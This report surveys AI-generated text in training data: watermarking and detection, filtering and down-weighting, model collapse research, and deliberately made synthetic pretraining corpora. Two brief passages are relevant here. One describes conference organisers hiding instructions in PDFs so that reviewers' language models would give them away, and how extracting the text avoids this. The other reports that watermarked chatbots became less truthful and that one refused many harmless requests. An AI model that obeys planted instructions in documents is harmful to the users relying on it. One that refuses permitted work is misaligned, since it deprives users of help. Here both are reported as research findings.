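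Claude's mark can also appear in human writing that Claude has edited, though Anthropic says proofreading may change too few words for the mark to be detectable. When Claude translates a person's text, the whole translation is marked because Claude chooses every word.

A filter that removes marked text could therefore discard an essay that a person wrote in Polish and translated with Claude. It could also keep an essay that Claude wrote in English and someone then translated with a different tool.

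### Do Content Credentials reach the corpus?

Content Credentials are attached to a file, so an article copied from a chat window into a web page has none. A PDF can still have its credentials when a crawler downloads it, but a pipeline that extracts only the text discards them. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The organisers hid instructions in PDFs to catch reviewers who broke the rules on using language models. A reviewer could avoid detection by extracting the visible text before giving it to a model. To keep the information in Content Credentials, a pipeline would have to read them before extracting the text and store that information with it.

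Images are a better fit because an image dataset can keep the original files. But Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that users can easily remove the metadata before posting a file. A developer can therefore infer little about where an image came from when its credentials are missing.

Watermarks in the image itself last longer. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the green-list method to favour certain patterns in the bits from which the image model Infinity builds a picture. At the recommended watermark strength and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector recognised every marked image after heavy JPEG compression and 98.8% after cropping. It recognised only about 20% after rotation by an arbitrary angle, though software could straighten many images before detection.

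### Sorting text without marks

Developers can sort unmarked text with classifiers that detect AI-generated text from its wording. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained one on human text and the output of 27 language models. With fewer than 200 million parameters, it is small enough to run on a lot of text. It classified 94.8% of texts correctly when they resembled its training data, but 86.1% when they came from four unfamiliar domains and an unfamiliar model, GPT-4.

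Drayson and colleagues use the classifier to choose how often each document appears in training, so a mistake need not delete a document altogether. If q is the estimated probability that a model wrote a document, its chance of selection is proportional to:

(1 − q)^b

The exponent b sets how strongly the method favours text that looks human-written. A document with q = 0.2 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.8 when b is 1, and 16 times as likely when b is 2. A document can be drawn up to ten times.

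They tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of human text and earlier models' output. When the mixture was half human text and half model output, the models trained on resampled data predicted human text better than those trained on the whole mixture. Their final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.5% to 26% lower.

Resampling even worked better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text can be useful, but extra training may explain part of the gain, because the resampled sets were 50% larger than the mixture they came from.

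*SynthSentry* instead scores a whole corpus, or large pieces of one. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability differs across three small language models. The score shows how far the corpus is on these measures from text written before generative AI became common.

In a small test with crude, repetitive contamination, the score rose with the amount of contamination (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount slightly more closely (0.97). The other two measures are meant for fluent AI text, which the test did not include.

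Running the three language models is also slow. It took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core. At that rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need at least 22 million core-hours. Graphics processors and better software would greatly reduce the time. A watermark detector needs only the key and some hashing, not a language model.

*SynthSentry* also tested whether contamination made a model less accurate, and found no loss for filtering to reverse. The researchers mixed documents containing eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% synthetic, then fine-tuned a small model on it. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts, depending on the type of contamination. When the filter removed three quarters of the corpus, it began to delete documents that stated the facts, and recall fell to six or five.

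This does not show that contamination is harmless. The researchers explain that the corpus had only 37 short documents, and the model trained on them often enough to memorise the facts despite the contamination. The drop in recall is more informative, because any filter that removes too much will eventually delete material the model needs.

### Measuring a corpus instead of sorting it

A detector too weak to sort documents can still estimate how many of them are marked. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread through a town without identifying who has it.

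Suppose a company runs its watermark detector on a million crawled articles and flags 10% of them. If the detector catches 39% of marked articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts the marked share at (10 − 1)/(39 − 1), or about 24%. Removing the flagged articles would leave most of the marked ones, but the company would have a useful estimate of its own model's share. To make that estimate, it would have to know the detector's error rates on ordinary web pages, including edited ones. The estimate would also leave out text from other companies' models.

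### What remains after sorting

Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents, of which 400 are synthetic, and a detector that catches 90% of marked documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If every synthetic document has a mark that the developer can read, the detector flags 360 of them and six human documents. Removing the flagged documents leaves 40 synthetic documents and 594 human ones, so about 6% of the remaining corpus is synthetic.

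If only a third of the synthetic documents carry a readable mark, the same detector finds about 120 of them and leaves 280, so the remaining corpus is 32% synthetic. A perfect detector would still leave it 31% synthetic. With the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured at 200 tokens, the remaining corpus would be 37% synthetic, or 29% if every synthetic document were marked.

Currently, a developer would gain more from access to other companies' marks than from a better detector for its own. Better detection would not help with older chatbot text or other output that was never marked.

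Deleting marked documents is only one option. A developer could also down-weight them, so that each counts for less in training, or tag them with a short line saying that a model wrote the text. These are the results for the same 1,000 documents, with the 90% detector:

| Treatment of flagged documents | Synthetic share if all are marked | Synthetic share if a third are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 6% | 32% |
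| Count each as a quarter of a document | 18% | 34% |
| Tag them and keep them | 40%, with nine in ten tagged | 40%, with three in ten tagged |

Excluding marked documents works best if the developer wants as little synthetic text as possible and can read most of the marks. But it also removes useful AI-generated explanations and human work that a model has translated. Down-weighting keeps some of this material. When only a third of the synthetic documents are marked, the two methods give almost the same synthetic share, so down-weighting lets in little extra synthetic text.

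Tagging synthetic documents keeps all the text in the dataset. A model trained on both tagged and untagged documents could learn how they differ, and a developer could then ask it to write like the untagged ones. But if only a third of the synthetic documents are tagged, 32% of the untagged ones are also synthetic, and the model would learn a mixture of human and AI styles from them. Recording the detector's result next to each document is still a sensible first step, because the developer can exclude or down-weight the tagged documents later.

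No major AI company appears to have said publicly that it filters its training data by watermark. Kerner and colleagues propose that the owners of image models do this with their own output, but they don't report any owner doing it. Anthropic's explanation of its text watermark doesn't mention such filtering. Claude's watermark is too new to appear in most of the web text that developers already hold.

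### Traces in models trained on marked text

Marked text that enters a corpus can leave a trace in the model trained on it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with Llama-2-chat, then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on them. They varied the share of the data that carried a green-list watermark.

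The researchers looked for the trace by giving the fine-tuned model other watermarked text and checking whether its next-token predictions favoured green tokens. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the result would have occurred by chance less than once in 100,000 times. This test requires access to the model's predictions, which an open-weight model provides. When a model returned only text, the researchers needed about 10,000 queries and training data that was at least 10% watermarked.

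An ordinary watermark detector run on the second model's writing is much less sensitive, so a pipeline checking for the first model's watermark will usually treat that writing as unmarked. The trace gives some evidence of how a developer trained a model, but it rarely helps a pipeline sort the model's writing.

The trace also weakens as the watermark hashes more previous tokens. With one token and a fully watermarked training set, the probability that a trace that strong would arise by chance was about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two tokens it was about 10⁻¹⁰, and with four about 0.04. Dathathri and colleagues used four tokens for SynthID-Text, so its trace may be faint, although Sander and colleagues did not test that method.

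Further training weakens the trace as well. In one test, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the probability of seeing such a trace by chance from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) likewise found that models deliberately trained to reproduce a watermark could lose it after fine-tuning on normal text. It also found that models needed far more examples to learn watermarks that barely distort the original model's output.

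A company could use this kind of test to support an accusation of distillation. The test would not help Anthropic with the exchanges it says Chinese labs collected between May and July 2026, because Anthropic did not introduce Claude's text watermark until August.

The image watermark BitMark leaves a much stronger trace. Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned two image models on 1,000 marked images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ordinary detector found the mark in 99.7% of new images from Infinity and 98.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different kind of model. An image company could therefore filter out its own pictures and many from models trained on them. But the mark would no longer identify which company's model produced a picture, because models trained on marked images, possibly alongside human-made ones, would also produce it.

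### Watermarks and safety behaviour

A watermark may also change what a model says. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested a green-list watermark and a method called Gumbel, which in theory leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for any single answer. Both made several chatbots less truthful, but the effect on safety varied. Qwen2-7B gave more unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused far more requests, including harmless ones.

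Verma and colleagues largely reversed these effects by generating two to four watermarked answers and using another model to choose the best. They did not test SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text did not noticeably change prose quality, but they did not measure safety.

These changes appear when a model generates an answer. A later model could learn from the less safe answers if a developer trained on them, but Verma and colleagues did not test this. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on watermarked data had little effect on a model's ability. The model averaged 15.8 across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming when none of its training data was watermarked, and 15.7 when all of it was.

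## Does training on model output make later models worse?

Removing AI text from a corpus is worthwhile only if leaving it in does harm. The harm is serious when each model trains only on the previous model's output. If developers keep their older data and keep adding human text, most of the theory and experiments predict a much smaller loss, mainly on rare material.

### How rare cases disappear

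Suppose 90% of human articles about descaling kettles recommend vinegar, 9% citric acid and 1% lemon peel. A model is trained on a random sample of 100 of these articles. The chance that none of them recommends lemon peel is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, even a model that reproduces its training data perfectly will never recommend lemon peel, and neither will any later model trained only on its articles.

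If each new model learns from 100 articles by the previous one, the share of articles recommending each method changes at random, and a method that disappears never returns. Eventually every article recommends the same method. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains that each method's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If vinegar started at 90% and lemon peel at 1%, there is a 90% chance that the last model recommends only vinegar and a 1% chance that it recommends only lemon peel.

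A normal distribution, or bell curve, narrows in a similar way. Draw M numbers from a curve with variance σ² and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean:

estimated variance = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_M − x̄)²] / M

The average squared distance from the true mean would be σ². But the sample mean x̄ lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, and this lowers the result by σ²/M on average. The expected estimate is therefore σ²(1 − 1/M). The next generation draws its numbers from the fitted curve, so the same factor applies again:

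expected variance after n generations = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^n

With 100 numbers per generation, an average of about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. In a typical run, only about 13% remains. The average is higher because the curve happens to widen in a few runs.

Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The expected variance then stays at σ², but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in an individual run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts, so the curve ends up narrow and centred away from the original mean.

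Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With a million numbers per generation, 99.99% of the variance remains after 100 generations. Pretraining corpora contain billions of documents, so random sampling barely affects common subjects. A rare subject can still disappear from a sample if few documents mention it. If samples contain three such documents on average, about 5% of them will contain none.

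### The 2024 experiment

Real models add two other kinds of error. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and training may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect of all these errors on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They fine-tuned the model on the articles, which cut its perplexity, or prediction error, from 115 to 34. Then they divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. They continued for up to nine generations, with five runs of each version:

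- In the first version, later models saw no original text and made five passes over their training data. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points.
- In the second, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's data and trained for ten passes. Performance fell only slightly.

The number of training passes also differed, so the original text may not explain the whole improvement. In one example without the original text, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

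Shumailov and colleagues concluded that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. They called for continued access to human data and for developers to share information about where text comes from. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reached a similar result with a simple statistical model of language, in which training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse.

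The experiment was a useful warning, but its conditions were harsh because each synthetic dataset replaced the one before, and the models wrote with beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so tends to omit unusual ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. That may be true for someone who has only the collapsed model and its output, but a developer who still has the original text can train a new model on it.

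### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away their old data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, with accumulation, in which that output is added to all the earlier data.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new set of the same size. When each new model trained only on the previous model's stories, prediction error on stories like the originals rose over the generations, and it rose faster when the models were set to favour likely words. When each new model trained on the original stories plus all the generated ones, error stayed level or fell. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the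 original stories, so the experiment does not measure what is lost when the original data is human writing.

Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant in a model of molecular shapes. In an image generator trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though far more slowly than under replacement, and the later images lost details such as glasses.

The mathematical argument uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation fits the weights to its data, then labels T examples for the next generation, with some random noise. Under replacement, every generation's noise adds equally to the total:

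error after n generations = E × n

Here E is the first model's error. It equals σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise shifts the weights by 1/n as much and therefore adds only 1/n² as much squared error:

error after n generations = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

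Accumulation might seem to win only because it gives later models more data. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let the dataset grow at the same rate but filled it with the latest model's output alone. The language models still got worse, though more slowly, and in theory the error grows without limit. These are the predicted errors in linear regression, as multiples of the first model's:

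| Generations | Replacement | Growing dataset, latest model's output only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

### The limits of accumulation

Even when the error stops growing, it stays higher than it would with only human data. If 100 equal batches all came from people, the error would fall to about a hundredth of the first model's. If only the first batch came from people and the other 99 were synthetic, it would rise to 1.63 times the first model's, so in this setting the developer would have done better to stop after the first batch.

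Accumulation also assumes that developers can afford to train on everything they have kept. If each generation adds as much text as the first, the original human text makes up only a tenth of the pool by the tenth generation. A developer who can pay to train on only a fixed number of tokens will then use a tenth as much human text as in the first generation. Kazdan and colleagues reported in 2024 that error rises gradually under a fixed budget.

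Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a harsher conclusion. They find that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also analyse linear regression, but with a single round of training on a fixed mixture. Let p be the synthetic share, and let D measure how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. However large the dataset, an error of about this size remains:

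remaining error ≈ p² × D

The remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, p, so a small share does very little damage. With 1% synthetic data, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of what fully synthetic data would leave. It rises to about 6% of that level at a 24% share, which is what Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, and to 25% at a share of one half. A developer would notice the effect of 1% synthetic data only after making all other errors very small.

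Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data broadly, as any data from a different distribution than the test data, so human text on the wrong subject would do the same kind of harm. In their analysis, larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data is poor, although this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

Their experiments with GPT-2 on short stories support the theory, but the damage does not always appear in larger pretraining runs. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no loss from one round of training on ordinary text mixed with rephrased text, but it did find a loss with textbook-style synthetic text.

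*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines when accumulating data prevents collapse under maximum likelihood estimation in general. If every generation adds n examples, then under certain conditions the distance between a later model's parameters and the true ones is at most proportional to 1/√n, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The n required for this bound grows very slowly with the number of generations.

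Two of these conditions are that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that no setting of the parameters rules out an outcome that another allows. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. A language model, for example, gives every token at least a tiny probability.

When the conditions don't hold, models can get worse almost immediately, even if the original data stays in the training set. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong. They designed the case to prove that this can happen, so it doesn't show that language models behave this way.

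Synthetic data can also do damage before training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies systems that first select the most relevant input variables and then fit a model to them. In a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, using labels from earlier models moved the selection away from the variables the system would have picked with real labels. Later models cannot recover a discarded variable, however well they train. Text filters could have a similar problem, since developers train many of them partly on model output, but Zhang and Chen did not test text.

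### Why researchers disagree

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They fall into three groups:

| What changes | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; growth without limit |
| Shape of the output | Variety shrinks towards zero; whole categories vanish or merge; rare cases vanish; the model produces things unlike any real data |
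| Value of more data | Performance no longer improves with more data at the usual rate |

Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In linear regression, adding model output to the earlier data, rather than replacing that data, raises the error by up to 64%. This is collapse if any rise in error counts, or if collapse means that adding data no longer reduces the error. It is not collapse if the error has to grow without limit.

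Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on synthetic faces, and its error doubled by the fifth generation before levelling off. They called this model collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Whether the 2024 experiment on Wikipedia text shows collapse also depends on the definition. In a 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is not collapse if the term requires error to keep growing or rare cases to vanish. It is collapse if the term covers later models writing text that the original model would never have produced, which happened here.

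Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. Two of them also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so they are not neutral. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously. An average test score can miss that loss, as well as changes in a model's opinions or style.

### Mixing in fresh human data

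People keep writing, so later training sets also contain new human text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that receives a new batch of data every round. Each batch mixes natural data with output from the learner's own latest model, with no labels to distinguish them.

In the simplest task, the learner estimates an average from everything it has collected so far. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with human data alone. If the synthetic share s is above one half, the error falls only in proportion to:

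1 / t^(2 − 2s)

At a synthetic share of 75%, a hundred times as many rounds reduce the error to about a tenth, instead of a hundredth.

The paper's exact formula also shows how much it would help to know where the data came from. The table gives the error after 100 rounds as a multiple of the error from the same volume of purely human data. The figures are this report's own calculations, which assume that the first batch is entirely human and that human and synthetic examples vary equally.

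| Synthetic share of each later batch | Keep everything | Remove all synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 27 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 163 | 100 |

Removing the synthetic examples helps even though it leaves less data, because in this task they contain nothing the learner doesn't already have. The benefit is modest at 24% and large at 75%.

On a rare question, standard training can get stuck on a wrong answer. Suppose the first training set doesn't say whether vinegar damages a certain make of kettle, and the model guesses wrongly. Its wrong answers enter later batches of training data. If the model supplies 60% of the later answers on this question, there is at least a 20% chance that wrong answers permanently outnumber right ones. If it supplies 75%, the chance is at least 50%. If it supplies less than half, the right answers eventually outnumber the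 wrong ones.

Amin and colleagues describe two methods that find the truth as long as less than 100% of the data is synthetic. In the faster one, the learner compares each new example with its previous model's answer. If the two differ, the example must be genuine. This works because there is only one model, the learner has a copy of it, and the genuine answers are always right. On the web, a page that contradicts ChatGPT may instead come from another model or a person who is wrong.

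### Repeated training of image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study what happens when a fixed share α of each generation's training data is fresh and real. If each generation's own error is small, an error from m generations ago shrinks by a factor of about:

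(1 − α)^(2m)

After five generations, about 35% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, but only 0.1% remains with 50%. Khelifa and colleagues also trained models for 20 generations on artificial data. With 10% fresh data, the output scattered further and further from the real pattern. It degraded moderately with 50% and stayed stable with 90%.

Fresh data does not remove every source of drift. Diffusion models usually stop just before removing all the noise, because the last steps are numerically unstable. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that this leftover noise builds up over generations even if each model learns perfectly. The output settles into a mixture of increasingly noisy versions of the real data. Their formula implies that an average sample contains the noise of 1/α generations, where α is the fraction of fresh data.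 That is ten generations with 10% fresh data and two with 50%.

In theory, developers can stop the build-up either by adding more human data or by letting each generation run a little closer to the end. Khelifa and colleagues also trained image models for eight generations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The images lost the most fine detail when the share of fresh data was low, but errors in what the models had learned caused this, not stopping early.

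### Models that learn from one another

Web text comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw them as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that learns from its output. Human data and models that no longer change are stable sources. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that keeps retraining without any direct or indirect data from a stable source.

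Their example has six models, A to F. A and B never change. C trains on the output of A and B and does not collapse. Neither does D, although it trains only on C's output. E trains only on its own output and collapses. F trains on the output of both B and E and also collapses, because training on B's output does not cancel the effect of training on E's.

This fits the success of distillation, since the teacher has learned from human data. Wu and colleagues assume that the models discard their earlier data each round, so collapse happens more easily in their network than it would for a developer who keeps an archive. Few commercial models are likely to train only on their own output, so cases like E should be rare on the web.

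### Which situation resembles the web?

The web most closely resembles accumulation with fresh human data, because Common Crawl keeps its old releases and people continue to publish. However, roughly 35% to 50% of new web pages and articles are synthetic, which is near or at the point where learning slows down in the analysis by Amin and colleagues.

Their threshold does not predict what will happen to language models. People choose which chatbot answers to publish, correct some of them and add facts of their own. If the kettle shop's owner gives a chatbot notes on a new kettle, the article contains information no model had before. Training on web text should therefore harm later models less than training on the unselected output used in most of these experiments.

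Rare subjects could still be at risk, because the synthetic share of text on some of them could be far above one half, even if it is 24% across the web. For example, the owner of the 18 sites on subjects such as eggs may have published more about some of these subjects than all human writers together.

Only a few generations of models have appeared since ChatGPT's release, far fewer than the 20 or 100 in some of these calculations. Models have kept improving, which is evidence against a rapid collapse. But more computing power and better training methods could hide a gradual loss of rare material, and researchers would need to test models on rare knowledge to detect it.

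Legal rules could change several of these conditions, including whether developers keep their archives. If Common Crawl removes old articles at publishers' request, or developers apply new opt-outs to old crawls, training moves a little closer to replacing old data with new data instead of accumulating both. The archive is so large that the effect would probably be small for common subjects and greater for subjects that only a few sites cover.

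Limits on the use of human works affect the supply of fresh data more directly. Suppose 40% of a year's new pages are synthetic. If publishers withdraw 40% of the human pages, the synthetic share rises to about 53%, just past the point at which learning slows in Amin and colleagues' analysis. Licences that bring those pages back would reverse this for developers who can pay.

AI companies' terms of service often have a less predictable effect when they ban training on model output. A ban can remove a link between models in the network that Wu and colleagues describe, but a model's quality depends on whether the models it trains on have learned from human data, not on who owns them. If a ban leads developers to train on a worse model's output instead, it could do more harm than the distillation it prevents.

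Labelling rules affect whether developers know where text came from. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) derives an optimal subsidy for recording text's origin, but it takes watermarking technology as given and leaves out people who fake the records. Even incomplete marks would help in the averaging task. If half of each new batch is synthetic and developers can read the marks on a third of that half, removing the marked examples reduces the error from 5.6 to about 4.1 times that of purely human data. If developers could read every mark, the error would fall to twice that of purely human data.

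## What happens when synthetic data is made on purpose for pretraining?

Most experiments that produce model collapse train each model on the previous model's output. Developers who generate pretraining text on purpose choose the generator's inputs and often discard some of its output. Training on this text often improves a model, especially when developers mix it with ordinary web pages.

Developers already produce very large amounts of synthetic pretraining data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. If all of these went into the mix, they made up about 40% of it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's open models,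 puts the combined share of filtered web pages and synthetic text made from web pages at about 49% of the tokens in the first three quarters of pretraining and 38% in the rest.

### Rewriting, inventing and checking

The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document, for example by turning a rambling forum thread about limescale into a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the thread, so the model has to understand them but doesn't need to know them already. Rephrasing also stretches a limited supply of good text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that the filters behind two popular web datasets removed 90% of the data, leaving too little for the longest training runs. They used rephrasing as part of their remedy. A developer who rewrites protected pages still needs a licence or a legal defence.

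For textbook-style data, the model gets only a topic or an outline, such as "water hardness, for beginners", and writes a chapter from what it has learned. Any mistakes and gaps in its knowledge end up in the chapter.

A developer can also generate many answers and keep those that pass a check. They could ask a model fifty times how much citric acid makes a 5% solution in a 1.7-litre kettle, then use a simple program to discard every answer that doesn't come to 85 grams. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia tool that builds such checks into dataset production. Programs test whether a database query is valid, for example, and a second model scores qualities that a program can't test.

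Some corpora combine these methods. Pleias made its fully synthetic corpus, SYNTH, by having one model write questions about Wikipedia passages and another write reasoned answers with access to the passage. According to *It's All Training*, a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. Without these questions, a model would learn that every question has a confident answer.

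### How much synthetic text helps?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports the largest set of mixing experiments. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters. The researchers measured how well each new model predicted text from various other sources.

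| Training data | Compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Only rephrased text | No better |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reaches the same error 5 to 10 times faster in longer runs |
| Two thirds rephrased, one third web | Similar to the one-third mix |
| Only textbook-style text | Clearly worse |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web | Worse |

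In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. But the web pages in these experiments were unfiltered, so the synthetic text was compared with weak data.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger comparison. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Training on DCLM, the best corpus of filtered web pages, gave an average score of 13.8.

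| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat DCLM, and the best ones were 60% to 80% synthetic. That is at least twice the share the Meta study recommends, but the two studies measured different things. Seeing a lot of ordinary writing helps a model predict it, and text full of questions and answers helps a model answer test questions, so the best ratio depends on what the developer wants the model to do. The effect of the table format also varied by task, raising scores on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowering them on a test about everyday situations.

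Synthetic data can also bring little or no benefit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of data in a later stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model: real web pages, synthetic questions and answers made from the same pages, and a mixture of both. The average scores were 44.0 for the real pages, 44.1 for the synthetic data and 43.9 for the mixture. The developers chose the real pages, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

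Results for SYNTH depend heavily on the comparison. In Pleias's own tests, a model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than models trained for equally long on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. Niklaus and colleagues, who used different tests and shorter training, ranked SYNTH seventh of eight corpora, well behind DCLM. Pleias acknowledges that its models lag on broad web knowledge, as expected for a corpus built from encyclopaedia articles.

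A bigger generator doesn't necessarily produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues found little gain beyond 1 billion parameters, and the Meta study found none beyond 8 billion. Variety in the generated text seems to matter more than the generator's size. Qwen3 followed the instructions for writing maths problems perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, often left its solutions unfinished, yet its more varied text made better training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) likewise concludes that varied ways of generating text are critical in training runs of trillions of tokens.

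Rephrasing is cheap because small models are good enough to do it. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of GPU time. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs 9 cents per million tokens.

The choice of generator can also create legal duties for developers who train on its output. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a synthetic Nvidia dataset written partly by Qwen and DeepSeek models. The dataset's agreement passes on requirements from those models' licences, which apply to any model that a developer trains on the data and then distributes.

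### What a check adds

A model that trains on all its own answers learns nothing about which of them are right. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show how much checking the answers can help in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often couldn't pick out the right answers it produced.

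A check doesn't have to be perfect to help. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ (phi) the chance that the check keeps a right answer, and ψ (psi) the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after the check if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below:

p* = φ / (φ + ψ)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are wrong, and the check keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The threshold p* is 75% here, so the check would still be good enough if the generator got more answers wrong, as long as the share stayed below 75%. Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on the surviving answers becomes perfectly accurate if p, the share of wrong answers before the check, is below p*, and always wrong if it is above. The proof covers a simple classifier that chooses between two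 labels and has unlimited data, so the accuracy of real models should change more gradually around p*.

The eigenvalue model followed the same pattern. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. When the generated examples were checked perfectly, accuracy nearly doubled.

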